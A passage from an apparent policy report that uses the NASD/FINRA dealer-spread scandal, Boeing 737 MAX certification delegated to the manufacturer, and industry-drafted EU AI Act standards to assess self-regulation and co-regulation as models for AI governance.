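The SEC had better evidence because it could demand it. Its staff questioned traders under oath and reviewed thousands of hours of their recorded telephone calls. In its 1996 report on the NASD, the SEC described a convention that senior traders taught to junior ones. A dealer whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to quote only in even eighths. Before May 1994, more than 80 per cent of the domestic stocks in Nasdaq's main market followed this pattern.

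Dealers who broke the convention received harassing telephone calls, and some colleagues refused to trade with them. A trader with 35 years' experience, who had served on the NASD's Trading Committee, testified that "economically, there was no earthly good reason" for the practice. The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers, but this kind of pressure can maintain a convention without one.

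The clearest evidence against an innocent explanation came from Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. The same dealers quoted the same stocks there in odd and even eighths almost equally, and about 85 per cent of their quotes were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Dealers who offered a better price on Instinet did not have to offer it to ordinary customers. They were evidently willing to trade at odd eighths when it did not reduce their earnings from the public.

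Nobody knows exactly how much the convention cost investors. The cost per share was small, but about 74 billion shares traded on Nasdaq in 1994. If investors overpaid by one cent on half of them, it cost them $370 million that year. Benston puts the dealers' settlement of the investors' lawsuit at $925 million.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD's Trading Committee, made up largely of market makers, discussed the convention on 27 June 1990. One member called it an "ethic". Two others said anyone who narrowed a spread could expect telephone calls. NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff attended. The committee decided the ethic was an "internal" matter for a traders' trade association, and the NASD did not investigate.

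In June 1992, a senior NASD executive wrote a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, and recommended protecting those dealers. The memo went to the NASD's top management, which again did not investigate. When *Forbes* reported the harassing calls in 1993, the same executive told his colleagues, "I believe this to be true." The NASD nevertheless responded to Christie and Schultz with public denials and research meant to discredit them. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD block publication of the results for $1,000.

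Meanwhile, the NASD worked hard to police small firms that used its automatic system for small orders. Market makers disliked these firms because the system forced them to trade at the prices they had posted. The NASD's New York committee, made up largely of people from market-making firms, encouraged close scrutiny of applicants likely to use the system, and some of these applicants waited a long time for membership.

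The NASD was much more lenient with market makers. Between 1991 and 1994, it brought six formal cases against the larger firms for refusing to honour their posted prices. It brought 13 in 1995 alone, after it learned that the SEC, its supervisor, was concerned. The SEC's attention explains this increase better than any growth in the NASD's expertise.

The expertise argument's first two premises held almost perfectly for the NASD. Good rules for Nasdaq required detailed knowledge of how dealers traded, and the people on the NASD's committees had it. The argument failed at the fourth premise, because narrower spreads would have cost them money. Christie and Schultz knew far less about trading than the committee members, but they had price data and no market-making business to protect.

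The case also shows a weakness in the simple delegation model, in which the expert chooses a rule and the rule takes effect. Congress had forbidden the NASD to fix prices, and the NASD never wrote a rule that did so. It only had to leave an unwritten convention alone. Limiting the rules a self-regulator may write therefore gives little protection if the same body decides which violations to investigate.

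The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. Its staff had known about similar problems for decades. In 1963 they published a study describing dealers who failed to honour their prices, cooperated when they should have competed, and sat on committees that set wide spreads.

### New boards and new rules

Until 1996, the NASD's by-laws guaranteed its member firms a majority on its board. Market makers also dominated committees that both decided whether to bring disciplinary cases and judged them. In 1995, a review led by former senator Warren Rudman recommended that the NASD separate its regulatory work from running Nasdaq and bring in more outsiders. The SEC announced its settlement with the NASD on 8 August 1996, and the reforms went further than Rudman had proposed.

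The NASD gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board and half the seats on the boards of two new subsidiaries, one for regulation and one for Nasdaq. Industry committees lost the power to veto disciplinary cases. Legally trained officers would preside over hearings, although industry members kept a majority on each panel for their expertise. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement, including an electronic record that would track each order from receipt to completion.

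The SEC also wrote new trading rules itself. From January 1997, dealers had to show the public the better prices they were offering on systems such as Instinet, and to display customers' offers that beat the dealer's price. Eisenbeiss found that spreads in Microsoft and Cisco narrowed after the rules took effect.

The old habit of avoiding odd price steps lasted longer where dealers could still identify one another. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found more odd price steps among anonymous quotes on the newer electronic networks than among quotes that carried a dealer's name. Dealers apparently still feared retaliation if they competed openly. The public rules and the anonymous networks reduced that problem without requiring any dealer to be more public-spirited, so it is difficult to say how much the new boards contributed.

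In 2005 the SEC published another report criticising the NASD's oversight of Nasdaq. The NASD had already begun selling Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

### How FINRA works today

Most brokers who deal with the public must now belong to FINRA. It writes rules, examines firms, brings disciplinary cases and decides them. Punishments range from a fine to expulsion, which usually ends a broker's business. Brokers fund FINRA through fees, and it keeps the fines it collects. Members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board.

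The SEC's control has grown since 1938. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes before they take effect, can rewrite the rules, and hears appeals. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a gradual shift from an SEC that held its power in reserve to one that is directly involved. It calls this shift "federalization" and considers some of it justified, because FINRA can punish firms and exclude them from the market.

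FINRA depends on its members' money, but an individual broker who dislikes its inspectors cannot hire a more lenient regulator. Credit ratings show why this matters. Companies and banks that sell bonds pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate those bonds, and can choose which agency to pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grade to thousands of securities backed by risky mortgages, and many of those securities later collapsed in value.

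An agency that fears losing customers has a reason to give generous ratings. Letting sellers choose which ratings to publish can also distort what investors see, even when every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has an independent 20 per cent chance of mistakenly giving a risky bond the top grade. If the seller can see all three ratings and publish only the best, the bond has a 49 per cent chance of reaching investors with the top grade. An AI company that could choose among auditors and drop the ones it disliked would have the same advantage.

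There is no unsupervised market to compare FINRA's results with, and the government shared some of its failures. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage that was a member of the NASD and then of FINRA while he carried out one of the largest frauds in history. Neither self-regulator uncovered the fraud before he confessed in 2008, and the SEC also missed it despite receiving detailed warnings.

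Critics object to FINRA's power as well as its record. In 2025 the Washington Examiner published a call to abolish the financial self-regulators, describing them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". Supporters reply that without them the government would need many more staff. An article in Lawfare argues that financial regulators have had almost a century to refine supervised self-regulation, and that it can deal with risks no company has enough reason to address alone. But much of that refinement came after scandals, and the supervisor usually had to impose it.

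### Alpine's constitutional challenge

The most serious legal threat to FINRA comes from Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA accused of taking more than $54.5 million from customers through excessive fees and misuse of funds, according to Carlton Fields' *US Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement*. FINRA imposed sanctions in 2022 and later sought to expel the firm. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA was unconstitutional.

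Alpine made two arguments against FINRA. If FINRA is really part of the government, the president must appoint its officers and the Senate must confirm them. If it is private, Congress may have given it government power without enough government supervision, which would violate the private nondelegation doctrine. FINRA is vulnerable to both arguments because it combines features of a company and an agency.

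In November 2024, a federal appeals court unanimously barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. The judges split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, and the majority left the appointments question undecided. For expulsions, the ruling restored something close to the automatic suspension in the 1938 bill. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) suggests the justices may have thought it was too early to take the case, since the lower courts had ruled only on a preliminary injunction.

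The case returned to the district court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, Howell held that FINRA is a private entity and rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that the eighth claim, that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury, belongs in an appeals court. Other challenges continue. A different appeals court ruled for FINRA on procedural grounds in March 2026, but Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* calls the decision "a substantive warning".

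FINRA has survived so far, but it now needs the SEC's review before it can use its harshest penalty. That review protects a firm or the public only if SEC staff understand the business well enough to disagree with FINRA. Congress created the brokers' self-regulator partly to avoid building a larger government agency, but FINRA's legal position now depends on oversight by a competent government agency.

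## Boeing and the 737 MAX: certification work delegated to the manufacturer

In American aircraft certification, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking, whereas FINRA's examiners do not work for the brokers they inspect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and authorises companies such as Boeing to confirm that their aircraft comply. How well this works matters for AI because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed an aviation-style AI regulator.

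In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who let Boeing leave it out of the pilots' manual did not know about that change.

### How Boeing's employees act for the FAA

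An aircraft design needs a type certificate, the FAA's finding that the design meets its safety standards. Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the work behind both. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the official reasons are that the FAA has limited staff and that manufacturers' employees know their own products. This is the expertise argument applied to checking compliance instead of writing rules.

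The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, but a programme it created in 2005 gave companies a larger role. Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who approve work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, who were called authorised representatives during the MAX project, but their job is to represent the FAA. In 2012 the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the programme had significantly reduced the FAA's say in who does this work. By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

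The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and to keep work that was new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team that the FAA convened after the crashes. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them had little experience. The staff shortage that justified delegation also made the delegated work harder to supervise.

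### What Boeing knew about MCAS and what the FAA learned

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The first version was designed for tight turns at high speed. The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

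Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The discount would have cost Boeing at least $200 million on Southwest's firm orders, and nearly $400 million if Southwest also used its options to buy more.

In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS, a new flight-control function, as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting minutes, if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. The House committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA about the plan.

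In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The finding later appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them reported it to the FAA. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share the documents.

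Test flights then showed that the MAX handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. According to the technical review, this changed MCAS from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

Within hours of deciding to redesign MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove mention of the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The omission also misled the FAA board that evaluates pilot training, which was not fully aware of MCAS and could not properly judge what training pilots needed.

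The FAA should have learned of the change from Boeing's safety assessment, which is meant to work out what happens when a system fails. But Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the more powerful MCAS. The technical review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not describe the low-speed version. Boeing had also spread its description of MCAS across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, while the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

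The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated that to Boeing too. The reviewers believed that if the FAA had been involved, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer.

In 2015 an authorised representative at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against the pilot on a test flight, a representative again raised concerns about false readings. Boeing colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

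Boeing's own managers lacked important facts too. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly, and had not heard about the simulator test. He made the decision without knowledge that his colleagues had, so Boeing was not the single expert that the expertise argument assumes a company to be.

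On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. The day before, a different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out which switches would stop MCAS. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

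### How delegated checking widened the knowledge gap

The FAA had the legal power to examine any part of the MAX, but it depended on Boeing to find out which parts needed scrutiny. The agency was supposed to review novel features itself, but Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an old system. That gave officials less reason to examine MCAS closely, and they could not discover that the description was misleading without doing so. The technical review concluded that MCAS should have counted as novel, but could not establish how anyone chose which items to present to FAA staff.

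The FAA did not know about the simulator test, so it had no reason to find Boeing's silence suspicious. The authorised representatives could have told the FAA, but Boeing's procedures discouraged it. Representatives had to try to settle a problem inside Boeing's unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand an FAA method for showing compliance, and then had to summarise the conversation for the unit. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

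The FAA's engineers also learned less because they did less of the work. The reviewers thought this might have left some of them without the technical insight to judge compliance, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. An agency whose engineers lack that insight has even more reason to delegate the next project.

Boeing also kept a problem unrelated to MCAS to itself. In August 2017 it found that a warning meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX jets. An authorised representative accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft with it. The FAA did not consider the warning necessary for safety, but it was part of the design the FAA had certified, so Boeing was delivering aircraft that did not match that design.

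More direct review by the FAA might not have been enough to prevent the crashes, because an agency that does the certification work itself still needs people who can find the flaws and managers who will support them. After batteries on Boeing's 787 caught fire in 2013, investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the gap. The House committee also reports that FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing on the 787's protection against lightning.

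### The safety record as a defence

Air safety had improved greatly while the FAA was delegating certification work. In May 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, reminded foreign regulators that US airlines had carried 7 billion passengers on 90 million flights in ten years, with one death. The technical review credited the certification process with a major part in a worldwide average of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It noted that most national aviation authorities delegate, and said that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator supervises it adequately.

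Elwell's figures are much better evidence than the chemical industry had for Responsible Care, and they make it hard to argue that delegation is always reckless. But they covered only US airlines. Both MAX crashes involved foreign airlines, so the figures left out the 346 people who died, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft type.

The record also reflects the work of pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Many of the aircraft in service were older designs that the FAA had certified before the 2005 programme took full effect. Two designs that Boeing developed under that programme, the 787 and the MAX, were later grounded.

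The MAX's fatal crash rate was far higher than the worldwide average. At the average rate, one would expect two fatal crashes in 5 to 6 million flights. The MAX had two before the FAA grounded it, when fewer than 400 were in service. Even if all of them had flown five times a day since the first entered service in May 2017, they would have made only about 1.3 million flights.

The record is therefore good evidence that manufacturers can be trusted with familiar work, which makes up most of certification. It is much weaker evidence that they can be trusted with a new function they have a financial reason to play down. The committee argued that the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent. Its report, written by Democratic staff, is harsher than the technical review, but the main facts about MCAS are the same in both.

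### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including the ways it can fail. Pilots' manuals must describe such systems. The FAA approves individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and the law forbids supervisors from interfering with their work. For critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating findings that depend on those assumptions.

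These rules address most of what went wrong with MCAS while keeping delegation. They help most when someone at the company has written down the relevant facts.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the bolts meant to hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal, so the FAA could not have obtained one by demanding it. The FAA had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for all new MAX jets itself since 2019, so this aircraft had passed the government's final check.

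The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations that included the blowout, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*.

### What the FAA has returned to Boeing

The FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue them again in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA said that its inspectors and Boeing's were finding similar production problems, and in July 2026 it returned the authority in full (Shepardson, 2026). It had also raised the production limit, which reached 47 planes a month that summer.

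The alternating weeks gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's, which it had lacked with MCAS. But Boeing knew about the comparison, and the FAA lost this regular check when it returned full authority. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, argued inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. The missing bolts support his argument, because an inspector would have had a better chance of noticing that they were absent while the panel was open.

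Airways points out that the decision covers individual aircraft and does not let Boeing certify its designs. The FAA has kept closer control over design certification. When it approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It approved the larger MAX 10 in October after thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported that this approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

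The FAA says it took almost a decade to review the MAX 7, whereas it approved the first MAX less than five years after Boeing applied. Direct review was only one cause of the delay. Still, an AI company releases many generations of models in ten years, so a regulator that wanted to examine each one this closely would need far more staff than the FAA had for Boeing.

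## The EU AI Act: technical standards written by private bodies

Boeing's employees check aircraft against rules the FAA wrote. Under the European Union's AI Act, private bodies also write many of the detailed rules, and most companies then check their own compliance. Elected lawmakers chose the goals, so this is co-regulation, close to the arrangement that did best in the delegation model. But the Act states many of its goals so broadly that the people who write the details also decide how strict the law is.

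The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its longest list of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, the courts and critical infrastructure. Technical standards spell out those duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules and a code of practice whose drafting was led by independent experts.

### From a broad requirement to a detailed standard

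Since 1985 the EU has regulated products through laws that state "essential requirements" in general terms, with European standards bodies supplying the technical detail. The AI Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards explaining how to meet such requirements. Both are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries.

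A joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, drafts the standards in working groups of individual experts. The national bodies then collect comments on each draft in a public enquiry and normally hold a final vote. The Commission checks the result against the law and its original request. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the text in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard.

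Publication gives the standard its legal effect, a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may try to prove compliance in another way, but in practice following the standard can be the only way, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. This September 2025 letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the AI standards.

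The European Commission made the expertise argument on the industry's behalf in its February 2026 reply to that inquiry. It said that turning legal requirements into specifications "requires highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and that companies are the main users of the specifications. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert advisers, because they would exclude AI providers and the committee would lose their knowledge.

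Even critics accept part of the expertise argument. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) says in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that laws would be even more complex if they had to settle every technical detail, but she objects to letting private organisations decide about fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire, and the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to show respect for fundamental rights. The Ombudsman observed in the letter that CEN and CENELEC would therefore have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

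The Commission supervises the work. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, where they explain the law but neither draft nor vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can also refuse to publish a finished standard.

However, the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Refusing to publish a standard would also leave companies with none to follow. The Act lets the Commission write a replacement, called common specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Without an alternative ready, the Commission has good reason to accept a mediocre draft, much like the poorly informed authority in Aghion and Tirole's model.

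### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added people whom other members' posts identified as participants and a few from sources such as conference profiles. In January 2025 it reported finding 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

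The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The LinkedIn search may well overrepresent consultants, who can win clients by advertising their membership, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports it online.

The Commission answered with a different count, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. According to the Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many people responded or how the group classified them.

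The two counts are closer than the dispute suggests. In Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 45 per cent of the people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. Counting the 24 consultants as independent would raise that share to 62 per cent. Whether the consultants are independent depends on their clients, whom they don't have to name publicly. The Commission delegated the drafting but has no systematic way of knowing the drafters' interests either, because the committee's platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them.

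Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. The national bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

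Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, and Microsoft co-hosted a meeting of the whole committee at its Dublin office in February 2024. A delegation's leader must present the position that the national committee agreed on, which limits what any one employee can do. But the national committees also lean towards industry. In the British one, more than half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society.

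### What consumer groups and unions can do

A participant usually has to join a national standards body, pay its membership fee and cover their own travel and hotels. The time required is a larger burden than these expenses. Giorgi describes taking part in meetings and gathering her members' views as a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. A large company can assign several employees to the work, some of whom have been writing standards for 20 years.

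The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise struggle to take part in standard-setting. On average it gives €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards. These grants cover their work on all standards, not just those for AI. The Commission says EU money offsets most of their costs.

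None of the four can vote on a standard, but they can comment, propose text and lead groups. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. Small Business Standards runs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. These roles give them more influence than the lack of a vote suggests, especially because working groups try to reach consensus. But small businesses also pay for compliance, so their leadership of a group is weak evidence of how much influence consumers or workers have.

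CEN and CENELEC replied to the criticism in a statement attached to the Commission's letter. They said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They also pointed out that anyone may comment during the public enquiry. However, their rules keep working documents inside the organisations, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identities and employers.

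The public enquiry gives people a real opportunity to object, but only after the experts have written a draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, says drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as a starting point, and the closer the standard comes to that policy, the less they have to change.

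### The right to read a standard

Standards bodies earn money by selling harmonised standards, so until recently the public had no general right to free copies. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. An overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing the standards the non-profits had requested, the court held.

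The Commission interprets this ruling as not covering drafts, agendas or minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal. It also argues that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process.

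If the Commission is right, the ruling guarantees access to a standard only when it is too late to influence its wording. While the first draft AI standard was open for comment in Germany, DIN, the national standards body, sold copies from €149.80, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In a decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. The finding is evidence against the claim that nobody supervises the drafters, but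 it does not settle whether companies have too much influence over them.

### What the accuracy standard leaves open

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the Act's accuracy requirement to show how much discretion a company keeps. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The standard provides general measures of accuracy and guidance on method, but sets no minimum score for putting a system on the market.

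The choice of measure can change which system looks better. Suppose a fraud detector examines 10,000 benefit claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. It catches 80 of the frauds and wrongly flags 400 honest claimants. It classifies 9,580 claims correctly, an accuracy of 95.8 per cent, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 99 per cent. Measured by the share of frauds caught, the detector scores 80 per cent and the other system scores zero. Measured by the share of flagged claimants who are guilty, the detector scores only 17 per cent.

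When a standards body chooses which measures a provider must report, it decides which mistakes the provider has to count. That is already a value judgement, because a provider that reports only overall accuracy can hide the 400 false accusations. The provider still decides whether catching 80 frauds justifies 400 false accusations. A standard could settle this by requiring, say, that at least half of the people flagged be guilty. The provider would then have to improve the system or flag fewer people and miss more fraud.

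There are good reasons not to put one accuracy figure in a general standard. A tumour detector and an essay marker need different levels, and some tasks have no agreed right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so nobody can just count its correct decisions.

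If neither the law nor the standard sets an accuracy threshold, the company selling the system chooses one. This provider must declare the system's accuracy levels in the instructions for use, which go to the organisation using the system and not to people accused on the basis of its output. For most high-risk systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance, and no regulator has to approve the product before it goes on sale. National authorities can later investigate, demand documents and order a recall, but they would have to argue that an accuracy score was inappropriate without a figure in the law or the standard to support them.

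Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus on process more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and their tests should be objectively verifiable. A standard that tells a company how to measure accuracy can be verifiable and still leave the most important choice, how accurate the system must be, to the company.

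### Whose risk counts

The Act also requires that the risk remaining after a provider has taken precautions be "acceptable". Judging that depends on how risk is defined, and the committee nearly adopted a definition that favoured companies.

Large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of the corresponding European text. The international standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the standard's definition of risk would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit.

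The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a different one. This is good evidence that public supervision is useful. The officials did not need to know more about AI than Microsoft's engineers to see that the text protected the wrong party. A supervisor has a harder time objecting to a missing accuracy threshold, because no sentence in the standard conflicts with the law.

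The researchers Yeung and Shaw argue that politically contested standards should be taken away from CEN and CENELEC and overseen by the Commission as common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. That would give the value judgements to an institution that the European Parliament can question. The Commission would still need industry's technical advice, and companies would still have a reason to slant it.

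### How late standards postponed the law

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but none was ready that year. The dispute over the international standard alone delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of stalling, but the group offers no direct evidence. Ordinary disagreement among many experts on a new subject could also explain the delay.

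The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In autumn 2025, the EU began to consider postponing them through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason was to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties applied. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

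The late standards therefore helped to postpone the duties on stand-alone systems by 16 months. The simple delegation model leaves out the value of delay to a company, which gains from every month a costly rule does not apply, even if it never weakens the rule. The new dates are fixed, so another delay by JTC 21 would not move them automatically. But lawmakers have moved the dates once, and companies may expect them to do it again.

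The first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, took effect on 14 October 2026, three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The draft standard on risk management went out for comment only in May 2026, according to the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A quality management standard covers how a provider organises its work, and Responsible Care's certified management systems give some reason to be cautious about relying on such a standard.

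### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the negotiations, and the usual standards process was too slow for the deadlines they set, so they had the Commission's AI Office organise a code of practice instead. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired the drafting. More than a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society contributed over nine months. The chairs released a first draft in November 2024, and the Commission published the final code in July 2025.

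In the delegation model's terms, the process for writing the code was closer to asking companies for advice than to letting them decide. Publicly known chairs wrote the code, whereas JTC 21's experts can write a standard that applies to their own employers' products.

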